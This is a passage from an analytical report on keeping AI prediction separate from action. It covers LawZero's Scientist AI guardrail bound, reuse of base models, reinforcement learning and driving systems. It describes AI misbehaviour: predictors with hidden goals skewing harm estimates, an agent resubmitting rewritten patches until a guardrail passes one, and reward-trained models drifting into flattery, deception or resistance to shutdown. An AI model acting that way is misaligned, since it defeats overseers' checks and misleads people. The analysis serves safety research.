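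Bengio and colleagues recommend testing for unwanted imitation with pairs of statements such as "The patch is safe" and "The vendor said that the patch is safe." A predictor should give the two statements different probabilities, and its probability for the first shouldn't change merely because a tester rewords or translates it. If its estimate of a plain fact shifts towards what the person in the prompt would like to hear, the predictor is still imitating a character.

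A system can also acquire a goal through a plan. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if a capable tool searches for the best way to achieve almost any goal, it may recommend turning itself into an agent with that goal, because the tool is its owner's most powerful resource. Critics replied that Google Maps doesn't do this, and that a tool told to finish one limited task and stop has no lasting goal to pass on. Armstrong answered that the instruction to "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not what the plan can contain. A pure predictor doesn't search for plans, but a scaffold that ranks plans by the predictor's estimates does. The warning sign is a high-ranking plan that gives the system more money, access or independence than the task requires.

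### Goals inside the predictor

A predictor could also develop a goal that nobody put into its scaffold. Proponents of goal-agnostic systems argue that ordinary training works against this. Suppose developers train a predictor on chess games by players trying to win and players trying to lose. If a preference for winning influences its forecasts of players trying to lose, those forecasts get worse, and training weakens the preference. With enough different people and programs in the data, hardly any preference would improve forecasts for all of them. This argument is weaker against a goal that doesn't affect the forecasts until after training.

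The theorem with which Bengio and colleagues bound this risk covers one harmful event at a time, which the designers specify, such as an AI system escaping human control. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a predictor that never answers. If the limit is a doubling and the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance when the predictor stays silent, a dangerous predictor is one that raises the chance above about 2 in 1,000. At every step of training:

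Probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

These are the two numbers from the discussion of auditing. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of predictors with similar training error, while the weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Suppose the dangerous share before training is 1 in a trillion in the low-error band, 5 in a trillion in the middle band and 2 in a trillion in the high-error band. R_shell is then 5 in a trillion. If training never raises the share in any band more than a thousandfold, C_bad is 1,000 and the bound is 5 in a billion. The dangerous share of each band after training is at most 5 in a billion, so the average across bands is too, whatever mixture of bands training leads to.

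If C_bad were a trillion, the bound would be 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether both numbers are small.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot, monitored by a guardrail, that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical messages each. To let this happen, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

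But a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates slow psychological harm might misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, at least 1 in 1,000 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say the calculation assuming independence is only illustrative, and acknowledge in an appendix that their estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error. This is probably the weakest point in the argument, since one badly chosen target for the health risk score produced thousands of errors in the same direction.

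The theorem also assumes a limit on C_bad. The argument for a low limit is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is hard to check because random weights almost never produce a low-error predictor, so researchers can't sample low-error predictors at random and count the dangerous ones. They can train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, and finding several would refute the claim. But 300 independent training runs without a dangerous predictor would show only that the rate is probably below 1 percent, and 300 runs of a frontier model would be extremely expensive.

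Bengio and colleagues also specify that the Predictor does not start from an existing language model, which rules out an easy way to build one. A language model has already learned from raw human text, so an argument that dangerous predictors are rare among random networks would not apply to it.

Even a perfect predictor might be unsafe with this guardrail. If each answer may raise the odds of a disaster by up to a factor of three, ten answers that each double the odds would all pass, yet together they could multiply the odds by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that the guardrail works over a whole deployment. One remedy is to set a total risk budget and deduct each answer's risk from it. The theorem also measures danger using the ideal posterior, which depends on the training data, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal.

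The same paper has a simpler result that does not depend on the bound on C_bad. If the guardrail would be adequate with the ideal posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit as the Predictor approaches that posterior. The result does not establish how safe the system is before then.

To look for a hidden goal in a real predictor, an auditor can check whether it consistently overestimates or underestimates the probability of harm. Suppose the predictor gives 2,000 ordinary events a 10 percent chance each, and 201 of them happen. It also gives 2,000 harmful events a 10 percent chance each, and 260 happen, which is about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected 200. Poor data or a hidden goal could cause this pattern, and either would be a reason to stop using the predictor as a guardrail.

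### Harms outside the proof

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. But its proof covers only the predictor's own hidden goals, so harm could still arise in several other ways even if every assumption holds.

An honest predictor can still help a user do harm. A burglar who asks which of three houses is likely to be empty tonight benefits from an accurate answer. An honest predictor can also be wrong because it lacks data or computing power.

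A scaffold can defeat a good guardrail by trying repeatedly. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly passes one harmful patch in 500, and an agent keeps rewriting and resubmitting a blocked patch. After 1,000 sufficiently different versions, the chance that at least one harmful version has passed is about 86 percent. An approval after many refusals is therefore a warning sign, and the scaffold should limit the number of attempts.

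Several predictors can also interact. If two newspapers each use one, which forecast comes true for the first depends on what the second prints. If each predictor expects the other newspaper to print "doomed", both newspapers print it and both forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to future work, along with attempts to manipulate the predictor through hostile queries or engineered data.

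### Harmful agents that other people build

The more people build agents on a predictor, the more likely it is that one of them builds something disastrous. If each of *N* builders independently has a chance *p* of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*:

| Builders | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% |
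| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

To keep the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 percent across 5,000 builders, each builder's chance of causing one would have to be about 1 in 500,000. The builders may not be independent, because they share a predictor and its flaws. That would make both a year with no disasters and a year with several more likely. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for deliberate misuse.

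Option value also grows with the number of builders, but builders keep much of the benefit while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and each builder has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one. The first builder adds $1 million in expected losses, almost ten times the $104,000 that an application was worth in the worked valuation. If only the first disaster counts, the 5,001st builder adds less than $7,000 and appears worth admitting, but only because the earlier builders have already made a disaster almost certain. An owner who admits builders one at a time could therefore justify any number of them after the first few thousand, so the owner should decide on the total in advance.

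The researcher who defined goal agnosticism accepts that it does nothing by itself to stop misuse, and considers the core abilities of a strong goal-agnostic system more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2023, the researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30 percent and attributed 75 to 80 percent of that risk, or roughly 23 percentage points, to misuse. A reader objected that keeping such a system away from everyone who might misuse it would require a powerful agent to enforce the ban, which would bring back the problem of giving an agent the right goal. The researcher replied that enforcement would need a strong system, but probably one that accepts correction and doesn't pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences.

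### What restricted access costs

The value an owner loses by admitting fewer builders depends on what they would have built. If all 5,000 would have made versions of the same application, the expected best is about 3.7 times sigma. With 500 builders, it is about 3.0 times sigma, a loss of 17 percent before costs, while the risk of a disaster falls from 99 to 39 percent. If vetting also reduced each builder's chance of a disaster to 0.01 percent, the total risk would be about 5 percent. But if every builder would have made a different application, admitting only 500 would lose 90 percent of the value. Restricting access therefore loses the least value when builders are competing to make the same thing, and the most when they would have found the unforeseen uses that make a separate predictor attractive.

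The owner can also restrict what users ask. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to the Scientist AI will have to be limited and regulated, but hope that two rules may be enough for a safe public version. Users could ask only for facts, and could not ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. A second copy of the system would block questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

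Predicting how many supermarket customers will buy bread at a 20 percent discount, or who will keep listening to a health service's messages, means predicting the behaviour of agents. If the rule about agents covers such questions, it removes much of the predictor's commercial value. If it covers only requests for an expert's methods, users may get the same information through factual questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one procedure from a million, and each question may pass a filter that checks it alone.

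An owner who answers queries through a hosted service can search the logs for such sequences, link accounts that divide a dangerous question between them, and cut off a builder. Keeping those logs has a drawback, since businesses may not want the owner to see their plans. Once the owner publishes the weights, users can remove the filters and the guardrail, and the owner may not discover misuse until it causes harm. The proponent of goal-agnostic systems agreed with a reader that openly releasing a sufficiently strong one would eventually amount to giving everyone a button that could end the world. An owner who starts with a hosted service can still publish the weights later, but can't recall them once they are published.

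## Applying the test to language models

Developers of AI agents usually start by training a large network, called a *base model*, to predict text from a huge archive. They then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and connect it to a scaffold with tools such as a web browser. The further training usually changes the same weights that made the predictions, so one network ends up both forecasting and choosing what to do. These systems therefore usually don't separate prediction from action, even though they are trained in stages.

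### Where prediction turns into action

A base model treats text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its penalty in training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.36 if it gave that token 70 percent and 2.3 if it gave it 10 percent. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by reporting true frequencies. The training text already exists, so no prediction can change what comes next in it. The effects of a base model's answer therefore can't change its score, and it passes the first question on the checklist for separated designs.

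Newer base models are less likely than older ones to have been trained only on human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that the training data of recent base models such as Llama may include text written by other language models. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example of a base model. Recent base models are still trained only to predict text, but some of that text may come from systems that developers had already trained to act.

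Different kinds of further training depart from pure prediction to different degrees. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, so it still predicts text, though of a narrower kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward answers that people prefer, so the reward depends on how an answer affects its reader. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result automatically. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding a model for solving a fixed mathematics problem doesn't encourage it to influence the world, but rewarding it for editing files until a program works encourages it to influence a computer.

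This training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. If programmers run their tests next in 30 percent of recorded work sessions like the current one, a base model should give "run the tests" a probability of 30 percent, and an auditor could check that forecast against other records. Reinforcement learning might raise that probability to 95 percent if running the tests helps to complete tasks. An auditor can't score the 95 percent as a forecast, because it is now the rate at which the agent chooses to run them. A user can still ask the agent how often programmers run their tests, but reinforcement learning has shaped that answer as well.

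The clearest separation is therefore between the base model and everything that follows. A company that keeps a copy of the base model can still build something else on it, even if the product it sells is integrated. An *adapter* preserves more of the separation. It is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights frozen, and anyone can detach it afterwards. While it is attached, however, the combined network still both predicts and acts.

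### What developers build on

The best public data on reuse come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models there and traced family trees from original models to those derived from them. Some trees were almost 40 generations deep. According to *Spanner* (2026), the site had 3,265,679 models by 23 November 2026, including 441,895 for generating text.

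*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) maps the recorded ancestry of about 685,000 models as of February 2026. About 244,000 were fine-tuned models, whose developers had trained the weights further, and 270,000 were adapters. Another 125,000 were *quantized* copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. A quantized copy may be useful, but it isn't evidence that somebody has built a new kind of agent.

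Most derivatives of open models are built on a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and counted derivatives with more than five downloads. The share of new derivatives built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research put the total number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448 by summer 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day, whereas Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Even the lower figure is strong evidence that one family of models can support a very large number of builders.

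It is less clear whether they are building on predictors, because none of these counts separates derivatives of base models from derivatives of instruction-trained models. Wei and colleagues call a model "base" if it has no recorded parent, regardless of how much it was trained on outcomes.

Many builders seem to start from a model that has already had further training. In one of the family trees, which begins with a model from IBM's Granite family, only 18 of the 146 descendants derive directly from the original. The other 128 all descend from two fine-tuned versions. Download figures are consistent with this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The text generators on the list were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and compressed instruction-trained versions of Llama and Qwen, all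 of which had gone through further training.

Wei and colleagues' main measure seems to support the opposite conclusion. For each model with both a parent and descendants, they counted the new models derived from it, its parent or both in the 90 days after its release. The score is the number derived only from the model minus the number derived only from its parent, divided by the total. If three new models derive only from the model, two only from its parent and one from both, the score is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. The average across 29,286 models was −0.53, so people mostly kept building on the parent.

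But that average covers thousands of obscure fine-tunes that few people would want to build on, and the parent may already be an instruction-trained model. Scores above zero became more common among models with about 149 or more derivatives. A direct test would apply the same formula to each developer's official instruction-trained model and its base model. If 300 new models derived from the first and 100 from the second, the score would be 0.5, and most builders would have chosen the instruction-trained model even though the pure predictor was available.

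Some laboratories still offer that choice. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) lists the Ministral 3 models, which the French AI company Mistral published side by side in base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions at three sizes. It also lists three reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on base models from its competitors, Alibaba and Meta. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares seven published descendants of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, including Meta's own assistant, other developers' assistants and a mathematics specialist. In these cases the base model served as a platform for outside developers, much as System/360 did.

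Access may be narrowing, though. Davinci-002 was the last available model in its OpenAI family trained without reinforcement learning. Meta, whose Llama models did much to establish open weights, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*.

A company can still use the option privately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares pairs of commercial models by which factual questions they get wrong, and infers that GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro share one base. It classes most later releases in the GPT-5 series as retrained models, so reuse of a base within one generation may not last long.

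### Generality or lack of goals

A model could attract builders because it has no goals of its own, or simply because it knows a lot and is cheap to modify. An undated table from Hugging Face lets us compare developers by how many derivatives each of their models has attracted:

| Developer | Derivatives | Models that others built on | Derivatives per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 271 | 497 |
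| Google | 74,703 | 350 | 213 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 17 | 2,284 |
| Meta (listed as "meta") | 38,818 | 72 | 539 |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 30 | 553 |

FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had more direct descendants than any other model in the data that Laufer and colleagues analyzed. But 97 percent of the derivatives of the company's models are adapters, many of which probably just add a visual style. Having many descendants can therefore mean that a model is easy to customize for one popular purpose.

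Model size also affects what people download. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about 75 percent of downloads, presumably because people can run them on ordinary hardware. Licences, documentation and good software must also influence what people choose. An instruction-trained model retains most of its base model's knowledge and is often easier to start from because it already follows directions.

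The figures therefore support the claim that general models are valuable platforms, but they don't show that the absence of goals is the reason. Builders who adapt an instruction-trained model are adapting a general agent, which was the alternative to separation in the worked valuation. The base model has a clearer advantage for a company that wants to do all the further training itself, as DeepSeek did, because the company doesn't have to undo someone else's training.

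### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues that a system limited to prediction will lose to agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. People want the result, and advice is only a step towards it. As AI speeds up every other part of a job, the person who approves each action takes up a growing share of the time. If a job consists of nine minutes of computing and one minute of human checking, even an infinitely fast computer can make it only ten times faster. Gwern's examples include YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a user would watch to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning.

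This is a strong argument against keeping a person in the loop, but a separated design doesn't require a person. A scaffold can act on predictions automatically, as the irrigation code did with the rain forecast.

Gwern's second argument is a greater threat to separation. It is that an agent can also become better at prediction, because it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to work on a question, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

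A search for a software bug shows how much these choices can help. Programmers know that one of 1,024 successive versions introduced the bug and that every later version has it. An agent that repeatedly tests the middle version of those remaining finds the one that introduced the bug in 10 tests. A predictor given the results of 10 tests on randomly chosen versions would still have about 170 candidates left on average.

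But the agent's advantage comes from choosing the tests, and ordinary code can make that choice. A scaffold could query a predictor for the chance that each version has the bug, then test the version whose chance is closest to 50 percent. If every version is equally likely at the start to have introduced the bug, this leads to the same 10 tests. The predictor can learn from the results as evidence without being rewarded for the choice of test.

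Some of Gwern's other examples, such as attention, don't require an agent in the sense used here. Attention is the mechanism by which a network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input. Base models learn to use it from ordinary prediction, with no reward for affecting anything outside the network. A separated design has the most difficulty when nobody knows how to write a good rule for choosing. A programmer can write the rule for the bug search in a line or two, but not a rule for deciding which of several half-finished proofs to continue. Reinforcement learning can produce such a rule from results.

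The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialize more than compete. He accepts that people will build agents and that humans need not approve every step, but he argues that training on static data is the most efficient known way to turn computing power into intelligence. He describes GPT-3.5 as a text predictor, which took 99.9 percent of the computing power, with a light adapter that makes it a useful chatbot.

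Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, so that percentage is probably too high for current models. The share of computing power is also a poor measure of the share of performance, because a final stage that uses little computing power could determine whether a product works. A better test is to compare a base model with its reinforcement-trained version and see what the base model can't do.

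### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the research on this question in 2025 and 2026 found that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. *NeuReasoner* (2026) summarizes a view called *distribution sharpening*, in which training makes a model favor lines of reasoning it could already produce but rarely did.

Researchers can test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it gave its most likely answer, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model succeeded on 23.5 percent of single attempts at these problems and solved all 29 at least once within 64 attempts.

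A scaffold may be able to draw out some of these abilities without any training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that choosing the first two tokens of a base model's answer and letting the model write the rest could be enough to make it reason about as well as a version trained with reinforcement learning. The cue works because of what followed it in the training data. When an arbitrary token replaced an existing cue in that data, that token triggered reasoning instead.

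This is encouraging for separation, since a scaffold can supply two tokens with one line of code. However, if recent archives include solutions written by earlier reasoning models, a base model's ability to produce the reasoning that follows the cue could come partly from the reinforcement learning used to train those models.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can add something new. In the study of the 29 problems, the researchers continued training a model for 2,000 steps after it had apparently stopped improving, and its accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. They concluded that long training can modestly improve reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and significant by the end. A new feature isn't necessarily a new ability, since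 a network may learn another way to do something it could already do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which studies hard competition problems, credits the training with "a few decisions the base model would not make".

Even if reinforcement learning added no new abilities, separation could still greatly reduce performance. Consider a task that requires 20 correct decisions. A model that gets each one right 70 percent of the time completes the task less than once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 98 percent, the model succeeds two times out of three. The base model is able to make each decision correctly, but a scaffold would need more than 1,000 attempts on average, and a reliable way to recognize success, to complete the task once. The scaffold can't make that many attempts if a failed one deletes a customer's files.

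The loss is therefore likely to be small for short problems whose answers a program can check, and large for long tasks in the real world. Checking each decision separately would help, because the scaffold could correct a mistake before going on. With three independent attempts at each decision and a perfect checker, the base model would get each one right 97.3 percent of the time and complete the whole task 58 percent of the time. Few real tasks have a perfect checker for every step, but a good separate predictor could be most useful for checking those steps.

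### Better answers and worse forecasts

Sharpening can improve a model's answers while making its probabilities less accurate. Suppose one answer to a question is right 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and a base model assigns them those probabilities. If the model samples its answers from those probabilities, it is right 52 percent of the time. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them turns 60 and 40 into about 84 and 16. The model is now right 57 percent of the time, but its 84 percent forecast is much too high for an answer that is right 60 percent of the time.

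A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct does nothing to prevent this, because a model that is right gets the same reward whether it claims to be 60 or 99 percent sure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions, and that further training made the match worse. An agent built on the further-trained model would get less reliable estimates of risk, even if the model answered more questions correctly.

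Reinforcement learning can also improve forecasts if developers reward accuracy. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al., 2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on questions about real events. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 and was better calibrated. This kind of training can be compatible with keeping prediction separate from action. If the model's answers can't influence the events it forecasts, rewarding accuracy doesn't encourage it to steer them.

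Rewards may also produce unintended behaviour. LawZero argues that rewarding a model for answers users approve of can encourage flattery and, in more serious cases, deception or resistance to shutdown, though its announcement gives no measurements of this.

Stopping at the base model would avoid that stage of training, but unwanted aims could still appear because a base model can simulate agents described in its training data. It would also lack the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the scaffold would have to refuse them.

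### The price of banning agents

The largest published estimate of what the world would lose without agents comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND. Sytsma simulated economic growth from 2025 to 2045 in two imaginary worlds. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never fully replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do people's jobs, including research, and companies can make more of them by buying computers. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, which might seem to settle the question in favour of integration.

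The median difference was lower, at 2.6 points, because a few simulations with explosive growth pulled up the average. By 2045, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times larger than Tool World's. A steady gap of 3.8 points would have made it only about twice as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of the simulations.

Sytsma's model calculates output, *Y*, from capital *K*, technology *A* and the number of human workers *H*. Agent World also has *M* AI agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people:

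Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *H*)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*H* + *ωM*))^(1−α)

The exponent α is capital's share of output, roughly one third. The difference between the worlds comes mainly from the term *ωM*, which Tool World leaves out. A separated design still includes this term, because an agent made from a predictor and a scaffold can also do a person's job. It therefore belongs in Agent World, perhaps with a lower *ω*.

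For example, an economy with 100 workers and 50 agents that each do the work of two people has the equivalent of 200 workers. If separation makes each agent 10 percent less productive, the total falls to 190 and output falls by 3.4 percent. If a government bans the agents, the total falls to 100 and output falls by 37 percent, with the same capital and technology. Sytsma's comparison measures this second kind of loss.

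Separation could also require more computing power per agent, which would reduce *M*. If it cut the number of agents by 10 percent as well, output would be 6.4 percent lower than with integrated agents. The loss could compound over 20 years because the agents also do research. Sytsma found that growth accelerated sharply only in simulations where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of researchers, so a modest loss of performance might delay that acceleration. The simulations assume that Agent World has already made agents safe, but the difficulty of doing so is much of the reason for considering separation.

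### What LawZero has shown so far

The evidence on ordinary base models applies only partly to the Scientist AI, whose developers rule out starting from one. They want a predictor that learns from records of who said what, and it could be more or less accurate than a base model trained on the same text. Its users would also start without the many prompts, adapters and software tools that people have made for existing models.

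LawZero's safety case, published on 2 July 2026, consists of a specification, a mathematical argument and a list of proposed experiments to test the assumptions. The announcement includes no results from a trained Predictor. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, predicts that the Scientist AI will evaluate other systems' actions more accurately and honestly, and block the harmful ones.

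LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety reinforce each other applies only to the Predictor's own answers. Someone choosing an architecture needs to compare an agent built on the Predictor with one trained end to end for the same job, and the claim doesn't cover that comparison.

LawZero could start with a much smaller comparison. It could train a Predictor and an ordinary base model on the same documents with the same computing power, then test both on questions whose answers neither had seen. It could then add a reinforcement-trained version of the base model, put all three in the same scaffold, and give them short problems and long tasks. The long tasks would be the harder test for the Predictor, but they will have to wait for a complete agent, which LawZero says it is still researching.

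## Applying the test to cars, weather forecasts and protein structures

Engineers have been building self-driving cars, weather services and protein databases around predictors for years, so there is more evidence about how separation works in these systems than in the Scientist AI. The systems differ in how many users share each predictor. A self-driving car's traffic forecasts are used mainly by the car's own planner. A weather forecast reaches farmers, airlines and event organizers, and a predicted protein structure may be useful to a laboratory that the predictor's developers have never heard of.

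### The chain from sensors to steering

Developers of self-driving cars traditionally divided driving into a sequence of steps. *Perception* software turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, with their positions and speeds. *Prediction* software forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds, and *planning* software chooses a path for the car. A controller then turns the path into steering and braking.

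Each stage receives only what the previous one passes on, so an early error can affect every later stage. Suppose a child is half hidden behind a parked van, and the perception software estimates a 40 percent chance that the shape is a person. Its developers have set it to list only objects above 50 percent, because that threshold makes the fewest mistakes on their test images. The software leaves the child off the list, the prediction software forecasts an empty road, and the planner maintains the car's speed. A planner that received the 40 percent estimate could have slowed the car, which would have delayed the trip by a few seconds.

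*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of this kind. Developers may tune perception to measures that have little to do with planning, forecasts may come in a form the planner can't use, and simplified or late information may leave out something important. Engineers could fix part of the problem by passing on the 40 percent, as a shop's predictor can pass on the whole distribution of demand. End-to-end training goes further because it also changes what the perception network learns to detect.

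The term "end-to-end" once meant a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. Guan and colleagues point out that many newer systems called end-to-end still produce maps, lists of objects and forecasts as intermediate outputs. These systems count as end-to-end because training adjusts all of these outputs to improve the final driving plan.

### UniAD and its successors

UniAD, which won a best paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2023, was an influential design of this type. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, put five tasks into one network: tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion, predicting which areas other road users will occupy, and planning. The stages passed each other lists of learned numbers, which can hold more information than a box on a map. The researchers first trained perception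 alone, then trained everything together, while still training the intermediate outputs to match labelled data. They compared several versions on recorded drives:

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with no intermediate tasks | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| With tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All five tasks, with planning built on the others | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
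| All five tasks as separate outputs of one network | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

The intermediate tasks reduced the collision rate by 44 percent, so explicit predictions helped the planner. But the version that trained the tasks side by side with separate outputs did worse than planning alone. None of these versions used a predictor that was trained separately and then frozen, so the comparison doesn't measure how much separation would have hurt the planner's performance.

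Integration also made some of UniAD's perception less accurate. Its maps of drivable areas overlapped with the correct maps by 69.1 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for a network specialized in perception, although UniAD did better on lanes. Hu and colleagues explain that they wanted perception to serve the final plan and did not devote the network's full capacity to it. Another team that needed a map of drivable areas would have been better off with the specialized network.

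The collision rates come from an *open-loop* test, in which the software plans a path but the recorded drive continues regardless. If a plan drifts towards the kerb, the software doesn't have to recover from the mistake, and other drivers don't react to it. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that nobody had demonstrated UniAD in a *closed-loop* test, where the car's actions affect what happens next.

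Matching a human driver's path is also a poor measure of safety. Hu and colleagues added three features to the planner, including a step that moved the path away from occupied areas. The collision rate three seconds ahead fell from 1.64 to 1.05 percent, even though the average distance from the human's path rose from 1.71 to 1.81 metres.

*UniTeD* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It tested the same kind of planner with perception trained separately and with perception and planning trained together. Joint training added 2.8 points on PDMS, a driving score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. This suggests that separation causes a real but moderate loss, although one research system's score can't be converted into a number of crashes.

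### What Waymo and Tesla have built

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved partway towards integration. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that developers can train end to end, with parts that communicate through learned numbers. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road in a form that other software can check. A separate *validation layer* in the car then checks each path the model proposes.

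Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its early collection of small specialized models became impossible to maintain as it grew. The company now prefers a few large models, but it considers a validation layer essential. This layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. It resembles the Scientist AI's guardrail, except that a car on a motorway has no harmless default, because stopping suddenly can also cause a crash.

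Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts this with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which are developing networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. It also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

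Tesla gave up a modular design that was easier to debug. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that the company had found it very difficult to write human values into code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives one of his examples, which is deciding whether to drive around a puddle. A programmer would have to weigh the splash against the risk of steering around it in every kind of traffic, whereas a network can learn the trade-off from human drivers. Tesla's training adjusts the whole system, from sensor inputs to controls.

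To recover some of the lost visibility, Tesla has built both tools that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions and a simulator for testing new models, Teslarati reports. A simulator can show that a car brakes too late without showing whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or misjudged the pedestrian's speed.

### How much the readable outputs reveal

A design like Waymo's fails the first two questions on the checklist for separated designs. Waymo rewards and penalizes its driving software for the results of its actions in simulation, and adapts the underlying model to the driving task. The design is therefore integrated, with outputs that people and other software can inspect.

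Those outputs may not include everything the planner uses. Hu and colleagues found cases in which UniAD failed to list an object but still planned a reasonable path, which means that other information in the network can compensate for a gap in the list. An auditor who read only the list might wrongly expect a crash or misidentify the cause of one. The auditor could learn more by deleting an object from the internal data and checking whether the planned path changes.

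The validation layer is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the planner's. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles, and the layer misses one in 1,000 of them. If the mistakes are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every 100 million miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths occur because both systems miss the same object, one gets through about every million miles. Waymo calls its layer independent, but also says the main model supplies signals for validating paths, so the two may share some weaknesses.

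Waymo adapts one underlying model into its driving software, a simulator and a "Critic" that grades the driving. It therefore gets some of the benefits of reuse within one company, along with the risk that all three share the same flaws. If the underlying model can't represent some hazard, the hazard might be missing from the car's plans, the simulated roads and the Critic's grades.

Waymo reported in 2025 that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million driverless miles. The crash figures are strong evidence that the system as a whole is safer than human drivers, although Waymo made the comparison itself. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that Waymo published its account of the architecture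 after a few incidents in which pets died.

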